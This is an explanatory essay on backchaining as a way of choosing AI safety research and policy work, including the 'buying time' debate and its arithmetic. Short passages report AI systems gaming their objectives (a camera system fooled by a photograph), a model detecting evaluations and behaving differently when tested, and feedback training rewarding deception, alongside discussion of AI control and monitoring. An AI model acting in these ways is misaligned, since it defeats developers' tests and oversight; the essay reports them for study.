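# Backchaining in AI safety strategy and the objection that it oversimplifies

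## What backchaining means

Backchaining means choosing what to do now by reasoning backwards, step by step, from a desired outcome. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, use it to decide which research or policy work to take up. In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez used it in the essay *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* to argue that many researchers should stop trying to solve the technical problem of safe AI and try to delay dangerous AI instead. Thomas Woodside replied that the method itself was at fault because it reduced a problem with many causes to a single description of the goal.

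The technical problem in question is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. Larsen and colleagues include in it both scaling (roughly, training larger models with more data and computing power) and progress in algorithms. The two kinds of research overlap; a training method that gets a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably helps somewhat with alignment and also makes a better product. Much of the worry in the field is that capabilities research may produce systems that match or exceed humans at most intellectual work, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), before alignment research has found out how to make them safe.

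Anyone who wants to affect that race can choose from many interventions. In this field, an intervention is work intended to change how AI development turns out, such as a study, a law or a programme of talks at AI companies. Backchaining is one method for choosing between interventions.

### From the aim to tomorrow's task

An undated, unsigned handout, *Theory of Change (i.e. back Chaining and reverse planning)*, presents backchaining as an exercise on a large sheet of paper. The planner writes down one to four terminal goals, which are things they want for their own sake (one of the handout's examples is that humans have good mental health). They ask what the last step before the goal would be, then what they would need to have in place or do to make that step happen. They repeat the second question for every answer until they reach a step they could take tomorrow. When they meet an obstacle,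 they ask how to remove it or how to reach the goal without removing it, and "find out more" counts as a step. Finally, they check whether each item is needed for the next step to happen, and any that isn't becomes a candidate for deletion.

Forward-chaining works in the opposite direction, starting from present knowledge, skills and opportunities and asking what they could lead to. In the handout's version, the planner lists their goals for the coming month and any task that takes more than ten hours a week. They ask why each one is good, then why that is good, until they reach a terminal goal. They then backchain from that goal to see whether there is a better route to it. A person can use both methods and switch between them in an afternoon. For example, a researcher who is good at experiments on language models forward-chains by asking what they might learn from those experiments, and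 backchains by asking what people would have to know before they could trust a very powerful AI. Both questions may well lead to the same experiment.

The handout treats "theory of change" as another name for backchaining. Elsewhere the term has a somewhat different meaning: the stated chain of causes by which an intervention's backers expect it to achieve its aim. The Wallace Foundation's *Theory of Change Tool for Strategic Planning* credits Carol Weiss, who worked on evaluating complex community programmes, with popularising the term. Weiss suspected that such programmes were hard to evaluate because the people behind them seldom spelled out their assumptions. They had a long-term goal but only a hazy idea of the "ministeps" towards it, so they paid little attention to the early and middle changes the goal depended on.

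Backchaining is one way to produce a theory of change. Someone can also start with an intervention they like, reason forwards to a good outcome, and write down the same chain, so readers can't tell from the finished text which direction the author reasoned in. Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation, names backchaining as a core part of its theory of change. It begins with an at least remotely plausible story in which the world escapes disaster from AI, then thinks about how to get there.

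Every backchain also needs a frame, the single description of the aim from which a person backchains. Different frames lead to different work. Larsen and colleagues wanted fewer researchers to start from "how do I solve the technical alignment problem?" They wanted more to ask how to lengthen the time until AGI, make AI companies more concerned about human extinction, and give those companies clear things to do about it, which they called "buying time". The alignment question mostly leads researchers to theory and experiments. It is unlikely to lead them to a conference for staff of competing AI companies, which a researcher who starts from buying time might propose.

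### A small example, drawn as a tree

Suppose the aim is that a developer does not release a dangerous model (a model being a trained AI system). At each point the planner asks what would bring this about, and the answers come in two forms. Sometimes several conditions must all hold together. Sometimes there are several routes and any one of them will do. Written out, a small part of the tree looks like this:

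- The developer does not release a dangerous model. Any one of these is enough:
  - The developer holds the model back. This takes all four of the following:
    - Someone has built a test that can reveal the danger. Either of these is enough:
      - The developer's own staff build it.
      - An outside group builds it.
    - The developer runs the test before release.
    - The people who decide on release believe the result.
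    - Those people accept the cost of holding back.
  - A regulator forbids the release. This takes all three of the following:
    - The law gives the regulator that power.
    - The regulator learns of the danger, which again takes a test that can reveal it.
    - The regulator acts in time.
  - The developer removes the danger before release. This takes both of the following:
    - A test reveals the danger.
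    - Engineers know how to remove it.

Following the first branch down to the developer's own staff leads to a concrete job, such as designing a test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The essay *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* gives a similar chain of reasoning for a worker at an invented company called OpenBrain. The company is more likely to listen to its own testing team than to outsiders, biological danger is serious enough that a bad result might stop a release, and this test provides useful information about that danger. According to the essay, the biggest assumption is that there is a reasonable probability of the company slowing down or adding safeguards because of what its testers find. In the tree, that is the condition about accepting the cost. Larsen and colleagues had the outside group in mind when they pointed to a project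 led by Beth Barnes to develop evaluations, as the field calls such tests, which AI companies would run on their own advanced models and which might lead them to delay a release.

The two forms of branching behave very differently once one attaches probabilities. Say that each of the four conditions under "the developer holds the model back" has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones listed before it hold. (The numbers are invented.) The chance of all four is

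0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41,

so four steps that each look quite safe add up to a plan that will more likely fail than work. Alternatives push the other way. If the regulator's branch has a 20% chance of success, and if the fate of one branch has no bearing on the other, both fail with probability 0.59 × 0.80 ≈ 0.47, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 53%.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* applies this reasoning to real plans and argues that they should include more alternatives. One of its examples is Google's safety plan, part of which relies on a "bootstrapper", an AI system that would help align later ones. According to the essay, that part can succeed if the bootstrapper can be aligned, if its misalignment is easy to spot, or if it doesn't need to be aligned.

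The 53% is too high because all three main branches in the tree above rely on a test that can reveal the danger. If nobody can build one, the developer, the regulator and the engineers all fail together. If the chance of such a test is 80%, adding branches that depend on it can't raise the total chance of success above 80%. Counting branches is therefore a poor guide to how robust a plan is, and one has to look for the conditions they share.

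Asking "What would I need?" identifies conditions that are necessary for a step, but together they may not be enough to make it happen. A planner can list many real necessities and still miss one. To check for gaps, the planner can ask at every branch whether the step above would follow if all the conditions below it held. This check can also reveal a problem with the goal at the top of the tree. If the goal is "this developer does not release a dangerous model", the developer could meet it and a competitor could release an equally dangerous model a month later. The plan would have achieved its stated goal without making the world safer, because that goal was only a stand-in for a larger one.

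People in the field choose different levels of goal to start from. *The Checklist* (2024), by the head of a technical safety group at the AI company Anthropic, starts from the development of broadly superhuman AI going well and sets out the major goals that a developer in Anthropic's position would have to accomplish. *You should think about what needs to go right* starts at a higher level, with a picture of a good society, and works down through threats and helpful developments to actions.

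### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists used the term first. In rule-based AI, a program stores facts and if-then rules. Backward chaining starts with a conclusion to prove, finds a rule that ends in that conclusion, and then tries to prove the rule's conditions in the same way until it reaches stored facts. Forward chaining starts with the stored facts and applies the rules until it reaches the conclusion.

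Means-ends analysis is closely related to backchaining. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built it into the General Problem Solver, a program they wrote with J. C. Shaw in 1957. The program compares the present state with the goal and picks an operation that would reduce the difference. If it cannot yet apply that operation, it makes meeting the missing condition a new goal.

The corresponding method in futures studies is backcasting, which John Robinson proposed for energy policy in 1982 and set out more fully in 1990. A backcaster describes a desirable future and works back to the policies that would connect it to the present, whereas a forecaster extends present trends.

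Strategists in AI safety reason backward from a goal, as a rule-based program does, but without the conditions that make the method dependable in a computer. The program has all its rules and can try every one that ends in its goal. A person who backchains about AI makes up the rules along the way, each a guess about what causes what, and has no complete list to check for missing ones. For example, the tree above has no branch for an insurer who refuses to cover the release, and nothing in the procedure would have revealed the omission.

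### Backchaining to local search

Alignment researchers also use the word in another sense. adamShimi (2020), in *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment*, described a technique learned from the researcher Evan Hubinger, which starts from a failure and asks how ordinary training could produce it. Developers train most current models by gradient descent, which changes a model's internal settings in small steps to lower a penalty score called the loss. Gradient descent is a local search because each step depends only on the loss near the current settings.

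The post's example is a system with a camera whose task is to maximise the time that a man called Tom spends smiling. The loss depends on whether the camera sees Tom smile, so the system could cheat by putting a photograph of a smiling Tom in front of the lens. adamShimi reasoned that a small change to this behaviour would make the loss much worse, so training that reached the trick would tend to stay there. The trick also beats most other simple strategies, because getting a real person to smile takes complicated action in the world. adamShimi concluded that such cheating should be frequent in practice, and cited a published list of cases consistent with this. The argument is stronger on why training would stay at the trick than on why it would get there. The latter rests on a guess that training would reach the trick from a large share of possible models.

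The technique has stated limits. It suits specific behaviours of trained systems, and it depends on learning algorithms not changing completely before AGI arrives. If a researcher finds no path from training to the problem, the path may not exist, or the researcher may have missed it. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his Alignment Newsletter, valued the technique mostly for countering vagueness, and wrote that it had exposed confusions in several concepts he had been using.

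Both uses of the word involve reasoning from an end state back to what would produce it. Strategic backchaining works back from a goal to something people can do to reach it. Backchaining to local search is a way to judge how likely a feared outcome is by working back from it. That judgement can inform strategy, since anyone building the test in the tree above will do better if they know how training might have produced the danger. In the dispute over buying time, people use the word in its strategic sense.

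## The case for working backwards from a good outcome

The main reason to backchain is that an AI safety researcher can publish papers, win grants and get better at experiments for years without making a good outcome more likely. Working backwards from the outcome gives them a chance to notice this early. If they can't describe a plausible route from their project to the result they want, they have good reason to doubt the project.

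### The procedure

In the exercise on the large sheet of paper, a planner starts with an outcome, which they should describe well enough to tell whether it has happened, and works back to a first step. The planner then tests each link by asking what evidence there is that the lower step would bring about the higher one, and compares the actions that pass this test.

*Theory of change*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives "backward induction" as another name for the method. This can mislead, because backward induction in game theory means working back from every possible final position, including those nobody wants, to find the best move at each step. A backchainer starts only from the outcomes they want, so they have much less to work out but learn less about how things could go wrong.

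Most of the value of a written chain comes from testing its steps. According to guidance on the EA Forum, reviewers should be able to see the evidence and assumptions behind each step, the planner's confidence in it, and who is supposed to act.

*Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* gives the example of a research project on cheaper ways to monitor AI systems. The author wants to lower the odds that humanity destroys itself with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One way to do that is to keep companies from building it unsafely. AI control, which means safeguards intended to work even if an AI system is misaligned, could let developers get useful work out of more capable systems before those systems become too dangerous to use. Monitoring is one such safeguard, but it helps only if the leading AI companies adopt it, and they are more likely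 to do so if it's cheap. The researcher should therefore either join an interested company or publicise the work well enough that companies notice.

Each link in this story raises a question. Can developers get useful work out of systems short of superintelligence? Will companies spend money on control? Do they pay attention to research from outside their own teams? The author knows that such a detailed story is unlikely to come true exactly as written, but accepts this because critics can dispute or check its claims. Somebody could check whether "companies will adopt outside research if it is cheap", but a critic would find little to disagree with in "Monitoring is good for safety".

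A chain can pass all these tests and still lead to a poor use of time. In another of the essay's examples, avoiding superintelligence requires international coordination, coordination requires politicians, politicians listen to the public, and one's friends and family are members of the public, so one should talk to them about extinction risk. The author thinks this reasoning is sound but doubts that talking to them is the best available action.

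In a comment, the author suggested that planners compare actions by picturing an archery target. For a treaty between the United States and China, the two presidents are at the centre, their closest advisers are in the next ring, and a policy writer whom those advisers read is in the ring after that. People in each ring have perhaps a fifth to a tenth of the influence of those one ring further in, so the writer would have between 1/25 and 1/100 of a president's influence. A programme aimed at people far from the centre could still be worthwhile if it reached thousands of them. These ratios are guesses, but planners need some estimate of this kind to choose among chains that are all coherent.

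### What people in AI safety have done with it

Backchaining saves effort mainly by ruling work out early. In the monitoring example, the author recognises two critical paths: raising the chance that someone builds superintelligence safely, and lowering the chance that someone builds it unsafely. Theoretical research on agents and goals may help with the first, as may some efforts to understand the insides of neural networks. Governance and AI control may help with the second. The author rejects any plan that is unlikely to help with either, without having to trace its consequences further. This filter is coarse, so it also rejects work on anything missing from its user's picture of the problem. For example, someone trying to prevent a small group from seizing power using AI that does exactly as it is told would struggle to place their work on either path.

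Orthogonal has used backchaining to narrow its research to two tasks. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* argues that saving the world requires an AI that coherently pursues a goal its designers chose, and that people can still trust after it has improved itself far beyond their control. The goal must therefore keep its meaning as the AI's understanding of the world changes. The post argues that human concepts are unsuitable because an AI may reorganise its concepts as it learns, and concludes that the goal must consist entirely of mathematics. The two tasks are to write such a goal and to design an AI that pursues it. Orthogonal sets aside questions such as "what does GPT4 want?" because the plan doesn't depend on the answers.

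The author also concludes that most current methods for influencing what goes on inside today's AI systems do net harm when researchers publish them, and blames a lack of backchaining for their popularity. Commenters questioned the premises. One was not convinced that strong agents pursuing a coherent goal are a viable form for capable systems in the real world. Another said they most wanted to answer the questions that Orthogonal had set aside. The author expects the plan to save perhaps fewer than 10% of possible worlds, but these would be most of the worlds that survive at all.

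Neel Nanda and colleagues also reasoned backwards, but reached nearly the opposite view of research on the insides of current models. They work on mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal parts to learn how it produces its behaviour. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why they gave up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks in favour of problems "on the critical path to AGI going well". A focused project now begins with a theory of change. The team uses it to pick a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal that would bring the world closer to being ready for AGI, and then looks for a "proxy task", a measurable task researchers can try on today's models. Nanda gave the same order in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

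Their worked example starts from the need to find out whether future models are aligned. Tests can't show this if models behave differently when they detect a test, so the North Star is to stop them doing so. The proxy task is to see whether researchers can suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. Anthropic had encountered the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic weakened the internal pattern associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

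The team at Google DeepMind also described the problems it had when working without such a chain. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features that people might be able to interpret. The researchers judged progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity and how few of them were active at once. Both measures improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable, or for what purpose. The researchers learned far more once they tried the tool on tasks with a clear purpose. For instance, their prediction that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. This is one team's account of its own mistakes, with no comparison group, but it describes a specific fault that backchaining could have caught. The team had no argument connecting the measures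 it was improving to its goal.

Google DeepMind makes an exception for exploratory projects. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that would validate what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they move on. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that this exception is too narrow because it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The objection is strongest in basic science, where progress may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet and so can't plan for. It matters less to a researcher choosing between two monitoring techniques.

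Working backwards can also add things to a plan. The author of *You should think about what needs to go right* had been asking how to prevent AI from going wrong, and decided to describe a good future instead. They sorted the result into four layers:

| Layer | What the author put in it |
| --- | --- |
| Terminal goals | People and society can keep moving towards better versions of themselves |
| Major threats | Terrorism with irrecoverable effects, concentration of power, gradual loss of human influence |
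| Developments that would counter the threats | Many AI systems with different goals, under individuals' control and aligned with individuals; a society hardened against attack |
| Concrete actions | For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or developing secure software |

The author's earlier thinking had lacked the layer of helpful developments. They had found it hard to derive a project from "no misaligned superintelligence", which describes an absence. Listing things that would have to exist made this easier, and it exposed a conflict within the plan. If individuals control powerful AI, some of them may use it for terrorism, so the future the author wants also needs defences that work without restricting everybody's AI. This made the author much keener on defensive technology, though they were less sure that adequate defences are possible in every field. They also admitted that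 they had drawn up the four tidy layers only after a much messier process.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. In the strategic background to its annual fundraiser, MIRI (2017) started with a desired outcome, asked how it was most likely to come about, and repeated the question until it reached interventions that people could carry out today. The list had eight items, with good long-run outcomes for humanity at the top. A lower item was an AGI project fit for the task, and MIRI's criteria for such a project included strong security, trustworthy command and a high priority on alignment.

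Some readers took the list for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explained that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen in the world if things went well. MIRI's own work concerned the last item, where it was trying to clear up its confusion and help future developers choose designs that were easier to align. It was not trying to build AGI. The misreading shows why a chain should name an actor at every step, since its author should not necessarily do everything the world needs.

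### When searching backwards is cheaper

Starting at the goal also leaves fewer paths to consider when each step has fewer possible predecessors than possible next actions. Suppose the goal is four steps away. With three possible predecessors at each step, a planner working backwards has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 paths to consider. With ten possible next actions at each step, a planner working forwards from the present has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 paths, about 123 times as many. In general, *b* options at each of *d* steps make *b*<sup>*d*</sup> paths, so a modest difference in options per step becomes a very large difference in paths over a long chain.

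Rejecting a condition early also saves a lot of work. If the planner can show that one of the three conditions just before the goal is hopeless, they can discard 27 of the 81 paths at once. Someone working forwards can also discard options, but often has to judge an action before knowing where it leads.

*Why people predict backward or forward*, an account of research on human planning, illustrates the point with a maze on paper. If the maze has many dead ends and only one route to the exit, a person who starts at the entrance will run into the dead ends, while one who traces back from the exit will avoid them. The advantage depends on the shape of the maze. Starting at the entrance works better when only one path leads out of it and many false trails lead back from the exit.

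Backward search loses its advantage when the good outcome has many forms. If each form needs its own search of 81 paths, 124 forms require 10,044 paths, slightly more than the forward search. Chess players face this problem in the opening. Checkmate can occur in an enormous number of positions, so players first build a general advantage and plan back from particular mates only near the end. A good future with AI surely has more forms than checkmate does.

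Planners can partly get around this by aiming for an intermediate state that leaves the final form open. MIRI wanted humanity to be able to work out what the best long-run future is, and did not try to specify it. The goal in the four layers is likewise a society that can keep improving.

The saving also disappears if the planner can't list the predecessors. The three in the calculation is the number that the planner thought of, and the real number may be higher. With twelve real predecessors at each step there would be 20,736 paths backwards, over twice as many as forwards, and a planner who saw only three at each step would finish quickly because they had missed nearly all of them. Even good lists leave large gaps over a long chain. If only one path works, and the planner has a 75% chance of including the right predecessor at each step, the chance that the working path is among the 81 is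 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32%. (The percentages are invented.)

For AI, this makes backchaining much more dependable when the outcome is only a few steps away. Someone who knows how an AI company works can make a decent list of what would cause it to delay a release: a decision by its leaders, an order from a regulator or court, a technical failure, or a shortage of money. Nobody can make a comparable list of what would have to happen just before superhuman AI turns out well. MIRI kept its chain short enough to write down by asking for the most likely route at each step. That is a sensible way to start, but it leaves the less likely routes unexamined.

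### Experiments on backward planning

In *Backward planning* (2016), the psychologists Wiese, Buehler and Griffin tested whether planning everyday tasks backwards counters people's habit of predicting that they will finish earlier than they do. In four experiments, they randomly assigned participants to plan a task backwards, forwards or in no specified order, then asked when they expected to finish. The figures below show how long before the deadline the average participant in each group expected to be done.

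| Task | Participants | Backward | Forward | No order given | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting ready for an imagined date | 232 students | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes | −0.35 |
| An imagined 12-page paper | 136 students | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days | −0.50 |
| A real project due within a month | 147 students | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days | −0.41 |
| A real project due within two weeks | 187 online workers | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days | −0.35 |

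Backward planners expected to finish closer to the deadline than everyone else did, an effect that was modest but appeared in all four experiments. The average Hedges' *g* was −0.39, where *g* is the gap between the two groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and a negative value means a later expected finish for backward planners. Backward planning had no consistent effect on how many hours people expected to work. Wiese and colleagues infer that it made people allow more for interruptions, competing demands and procrastination.

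The last experiment included a follow-up two weeks later, when 125 participants reported having finished. On average, forward planners had finished 1.9 days later than they predicted, people with no set order 1.2 days later, and backward planners 0.2 days later. Wiese and colleagues credit more realistic predictions for this, but their averages suggest that these are only part of the explanation. Among those who finished, backward planners and people with no set order had predicted almost the same date (2.8 and 3.0 days before the deadline, respectively), and most of the gap between these two groups came from the backward planners finishing earlier. The difference in finishing times was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. The comparison also leaves out the 62 people who had not finished or did not answer, and some of the worst predictions were probably for unfinished projects.

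It is less clear why backward planning works. In three of the experiments, backward planners reported more new insights, and in two they expected more obstacles. They listed reliably more steps only in the experiment about the date. The paper's pooled results look stronger, but its table gives almost identical effect sizes for the first and last experiments. The last experiment's figure for the number of steps can't be right, because the table gives an effect of 0.24 and the group averages imply one close to zero. The finishing-time figures do match the averages.

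Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017), in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, ran five studies in which students planned for schoolwork, tests, comprehensive exams or important job interviews, some in chronological order and some in reverse. KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School* puts the total at about 300 university students. The researchers found that backward planners were more motivated, expected more strongly to reach their goals, felt less time pressure and performed better, though the abstract doesn't give the size of these effects. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* adds that planning order made no difference for relatively simple goals. For complex ones, such as preparing for a comprehensive exam, backward planners saw the necessary steps more clearly and kept to their plans.

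The two sets of results are in some tension. Wiese and colleagues think backward planning helps because it draws attention to what could cause delay. One explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's account is that people who plan backwards take success for granted, while people who plan forwards have to think through what might prevent it. Backward planning may make people both more cautious about dates and more hopeful about the result. That combination is good for a student, but in AI safety it would also have a drawback, because a planner who starts by assuming that the world survived may not be critical enough of the steps leading there.

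Sharp and Eldar (2024), in *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction*, tested the argument about the number of paths to search, which neither group of researchers had tested. In six experiments with 1,299 participants, people learned over many trials which emojis tended to follow which, then chose actions that would lead to emojis worth large rewards. They reasoned backwards from the reward when possible futures outnumbered possible starting points, and switched to reasoning forwards when starting points outnumbered futures. People thus reason in the direction that leaves fewer paths to search, at least once they have learned how one event leads to another.

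The same research also revealed a bias in the simple form of backward prediction that Sharp and Eldar modelled. People who reason backwards can confuse what most often comes before success with what is most likely to produce it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 groups try quiet lobbying and 30 succeed, while 20 groups try lawsuits and 12 succeed. Someone looking back from the 42 successes will see that 71% came from lobbying, although a lawsuit was twice as likely to work. MIRI's question about the most likely way for an outcome to occur carries this risk. The answer may be a route that many people will try anyway, and an extra person might do more good on a rarer one.

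### From familiar tasks to an unsolved problem

The participants in these studies mostly knew what their tasks involved. A student planning a paper knows that it needs sources, a draft and revision, and working backwards may help them remember the revision. Sharp and Eldar's participants repeatedly saw the emojis follow one another before they were asked to plan. Nobody has seen a society make superhuman AI safe. Park and colleagues' finding that the benefit is larger for complex goals may not carry over to this problem, because a comprehensive exam is complex only in having many parts, and other students have already passed it.

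The results apply best to the lower end of a chain, where AI safety work resembles other work. A team that has to finish a safety test before a company releases a model has a deadline and a fairly well-understood job. It would probably do well to plan back from the release date and to assume it will finish later than it first estimates. The same goes for campaigners who need a bill to pass before a legislature's session ends. Even these cases involve some guesswork, because participants in the experiments planned alone, and Wiese and colleagues left open whether the method works for groups.

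They also suggested that backward planning might help most with distant projects, because people tend to picture the far future in an oversimplified way. None of their tasks ran for more than about a month, so this remains a prediction. If it holds, backward planning would be more useful for estimating how long a ten-year research programme will take than for deciding whether the programme can succeed. A student who grows more confident by planning backwards from an exam may study harder and get a better mark, but confidence helps a research team much less if one of the steps in its plan is a discovery that nobody has made.

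## How backchaining led to the proposal to buy time

Until a few months before publishing their essay, Larsen and colleagues nearly always encouraged technically skilled people to work on the core problems of alignment. When they wrote it, they thought many people could help more by giving the strongest researchers more time than by joining them.

The step before a solution to alignment is enough research, and research takes time. According to the essay, how much time is left depends largely on how fast the leading AI companies go. A diagram in the essay shows the next step back, with an arrow leading to "more time" from two combined conditions, "labs take AGI x-risk seriously" (x-risk is short for existential risk, such as human extinction) and "labs have concrete things they can do". Both conditions matter, because a worried company that knows of nothing to do will probably carry on, and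 so will a company that has a list of measures but isn't worried. People therefore have to persuade the companies and devise the measures. The follow-up post, *Ways to buy time*, added a third condition, the cost of the measures.

Larsen and colleagues expected a company that met these conditions to do less capabilities research, agree with competitors not to race, publish fewer of its advances, and be slower to release AGI or scale up existing models. To illustrate how publishing advances speeds up AI development, they cited PaLM, a large language model whose developers reported that running layers in parallel made it 15% faster. They reasoned that PaLM would have been about 15% slower if nobody had published that trick. A commenter objected that PaLM would have been just as fast without the PaLM paper. The example supports their point only if PaLM's developers took the trick from someone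 else's paper, which Larsen and colleagues did not show.

They also listed some background assumptions. They thought AGI was likely to arrive in 5 to 15 years, between about 2027 and 2037. A year's delay adds 20% to the remaining time if AGI is five years away, but only 2% if it is fifty years away. They assumed that alignment is hard and that current approaches will probably fail; if it were easy, researchers would have little use for extra time. They also thought existing efforts fell far short of what they would expect to see in a world that survives, which left room for more ambitious projects.

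They tried backchaining from several descriptions of the aim and chose "buying time" because they found it the most useful. Woodside criticised this choice.

### What buying time would involve

The essay and its follow-up describe seven main kinds of work:

| Intervention | How it would cause delay | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct outreach | AI researchers who haven't heard the arguments about extinction become more cautious | Talks and one-to-one conversations at AI companies |
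| More concrete arguments | Researchers who distrust abstract arguments see the same problems in real systems | Lauro Langosco's paper on an AI agent that seemed to learn one goal but had learned another |
| Demonstrations of failure | A company sees dangerous behaviour in its own model and holds it back | Beth Barnes's evaluations project |
| Criticism of alignment proposals | Researchers learn that a method they were counting on may not work | Arguments that training on human feedback rewards deceiving the human |
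| Joint events | Alignment researchers and staff of competing companies come to trust one another | A retreat on interpretability that Anthropic organised |
| Support for safety teams | Teams inside companies push for less publication and more careful release | Joining a safety or governance team at OpenAI or DeepMind |
| Safety standards | One company adopts a policy and others copy it | OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a project that is close to AGI |

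Larsen and colleagues recommended that about 40–60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, and estimated that about 20% already did. For community-builders, who mostly recruit and train new alignment researchers, they recommended 20–40%, up from about 10%. Their closing section instead gives single figures, which some of the comments quote. There they recommended raising the share of researchers buying time from 20% to 50%, and the share of community-builders from 10% to 30%.

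The 20% figure was only an impression, and it depends on what counts as buying time. One commenter thought that close to half the field was already doing so, if evaluations, demonstrations of failure and safety work inside AI companies were included. The commenter worried that people were drifting into such work by default and that there was already too much of it.

The recommendation would also change daily work less than its name suggests. *Ways to buy time* ranked direct outreach to AGI researchers, demonstrations of failure and joint events as the three most important interventions, but one or two very competent teams would be enough to run the events. The three interventions with room for many people were demonstrations of failure, more concrete arguments and criticism of alignment proposals, all of which are technical research. Most people who followed the advice would have kept running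 experiments and writing papers, but with AI companies as their main audience.

Governments are largely missing from the list. Larsen and colleagues said they had less experience with people in AI governance and even less with interventions involving government. A commenter, Mau, thought many people in the field dismiss governments as hopeless because they know them mainly from the news. Mau pointed out that the United States government has a discretionary budget of about $1.5 trillion a year and hosts the leading AI companies, so its possible interventions deserve serious study.

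### One person's year against everybody's

The first reason that Larsen and colleagues gave for buying time is that a one-year delay gives every alignment researcher another year. This can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose that *N* researchers each produce the same amount of useful alignment work per year, *w*. Someone who spends a year on alignment research adds *w*. Someone who spends the year postponing AGI by *d* years gives all *N* researchers *d* more years, which adds *N* × *w* × *d*. Postponing is the better use of the year if

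*N* × *w* × *d* > *w*, which means *d* > 1/*N*.

With 300 researchers, 1/*N* of a year is about 1.2 days. This is an expected value, so a researcher with a 1% chance of postponing AGI by four months, and otherwise no effect, roughly reaches it. The commenter Emrik, who worked through a similar calculation, could not remember a single sentence ever changing their mind so much or so fast. Emrik later became less optimistic about buying time but still thought it promising.

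The threshold is higher for more productive people because it equals a person's share of the field's output. Someone ten times as productive as each of the other 299 researchers produces 10/309 of the total, so they would have to postpone AGI by nearly 12 days.

Larsen and colleagues think the real differences are much larger. They find it plausible that the best researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If ten of the 300 each produce 100 times as much as each of the other 290, one of the 290 breaks even by postponing AGI for about seven hours, while one of the ten has to postpone it for 28 days. That is why Larsen and colleagues wanted the best researchers to stay where they were and many of the others to buy time for them.

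The inequality describes one person deciding alone, and it makes moving a large part of the field look better than it is. Under the essay's closing figures, the number of people working directly on alignment would fall from 240 to 150 in a field of 300. If AGI is ten years away, everyone is equally productive, and the 90 people who switch never return, the field loses 900 researcher-years of direct work, and the remaining 150 people need six extra years to make up the loss. If the 90 are much less productive than the rest and do only 5% of the direct work, a delay of a little over six months is enough. The case for such a large reallocation therefore depends heavily on whether the right people move.

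Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour of a researcher's time spent on buying time would yield, on average, between 1.5 and 5 "quality-adjusted" hours of alignment research. If all hours are of equal quality, this corresponds to a delay of between 1.8 and 6 days for each researcher-year spent on buying time, in a field of 300 researchers. They considered their assumptions conservative, partly because the estimate left out their belief that alignment research depends more on exceptional talent than buying time does. But they had not published the calculation and were still revising it, so nobody else could check it. At the lower end, the advantage over doing alignment research directly would disappear if one of the factors they multiplied together were 50% too high.

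The inequality also counts only a researcher's own output. Emrik asked how it accounts for a technical idea that makes everyone who learns it slightly more efficient. A method that makes 300 people 1% more productive for ten years adds 30 researcher-years, about as much as postponing AGI by five weeks. Such ideas take time to spread, so there is reason to look for them early. But Emrik recognised that the effects of outreach can compound too, and did not know how to weigh the two. Growth in the field favours delay, because more people would be there to use the extra time.

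In all of this, delay is valuable only because it allows more research. Seven weeks after the essay appeared, Grace (2022) made a more direct case for delay in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. If people fear that someone will build a machine that destroys humanity, an obvious option is to try to stop anyone from building it, at least while nobody knows how dangerous it would be. On that view, a delay could be worthwhile even if alignment researchers made little use of it.

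### Three hundred people against thirty thousand

Akash Wasil also posted the essay on the EA Forum, where the commenter Linch objected that buying time ought to be about a hundred times less efficient than alignment research, because about a hundred times as many people were advancing capabilities as working on alignment. Linch had heard that there were about 300 alignment researchers and guessed that about 30,000 people were advancing capabilities. Emrik replied that the 30,000 cancel out because they bring the deadline closer for both kinds of work, so an average researcher who switches to buying time still needs to save only 0.3% of a year for each year they spend on it.

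Linch's hundred and Emrik's 0.3% are compatible. If the speed of progress depends on how many people work on capabilities, postponing AGI by 1/300 of a year means removing 30,000/300 = 100 researcher-years of capabilities work. Someone who tried to do this by talking individuals out of their jobs would have to get a hundred of them to stop for a year, then do it again the next year, which hardly anybody could manage. Helping to get one leading company to hold back a model for a month may require convincing only a few decision-makers. By this arithmetic, buying time looks like a good strategy when it works through rules and a few important decisions, but not when it relies on persuading researchers one at a time.

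Max Clarke suggested that the relevant groups were smaller, with perhaps 30 people advancing the frontier of alignment and 3,000 advancing the frontier of capabilities, which is still a ratio of 1 to 100. But if the remaining 270 alignment researchers could influence those 3,000, each would need to reach about 11 people, which Clarke thought would make the odds less bad. Clarke stressed that this was a very big "if".

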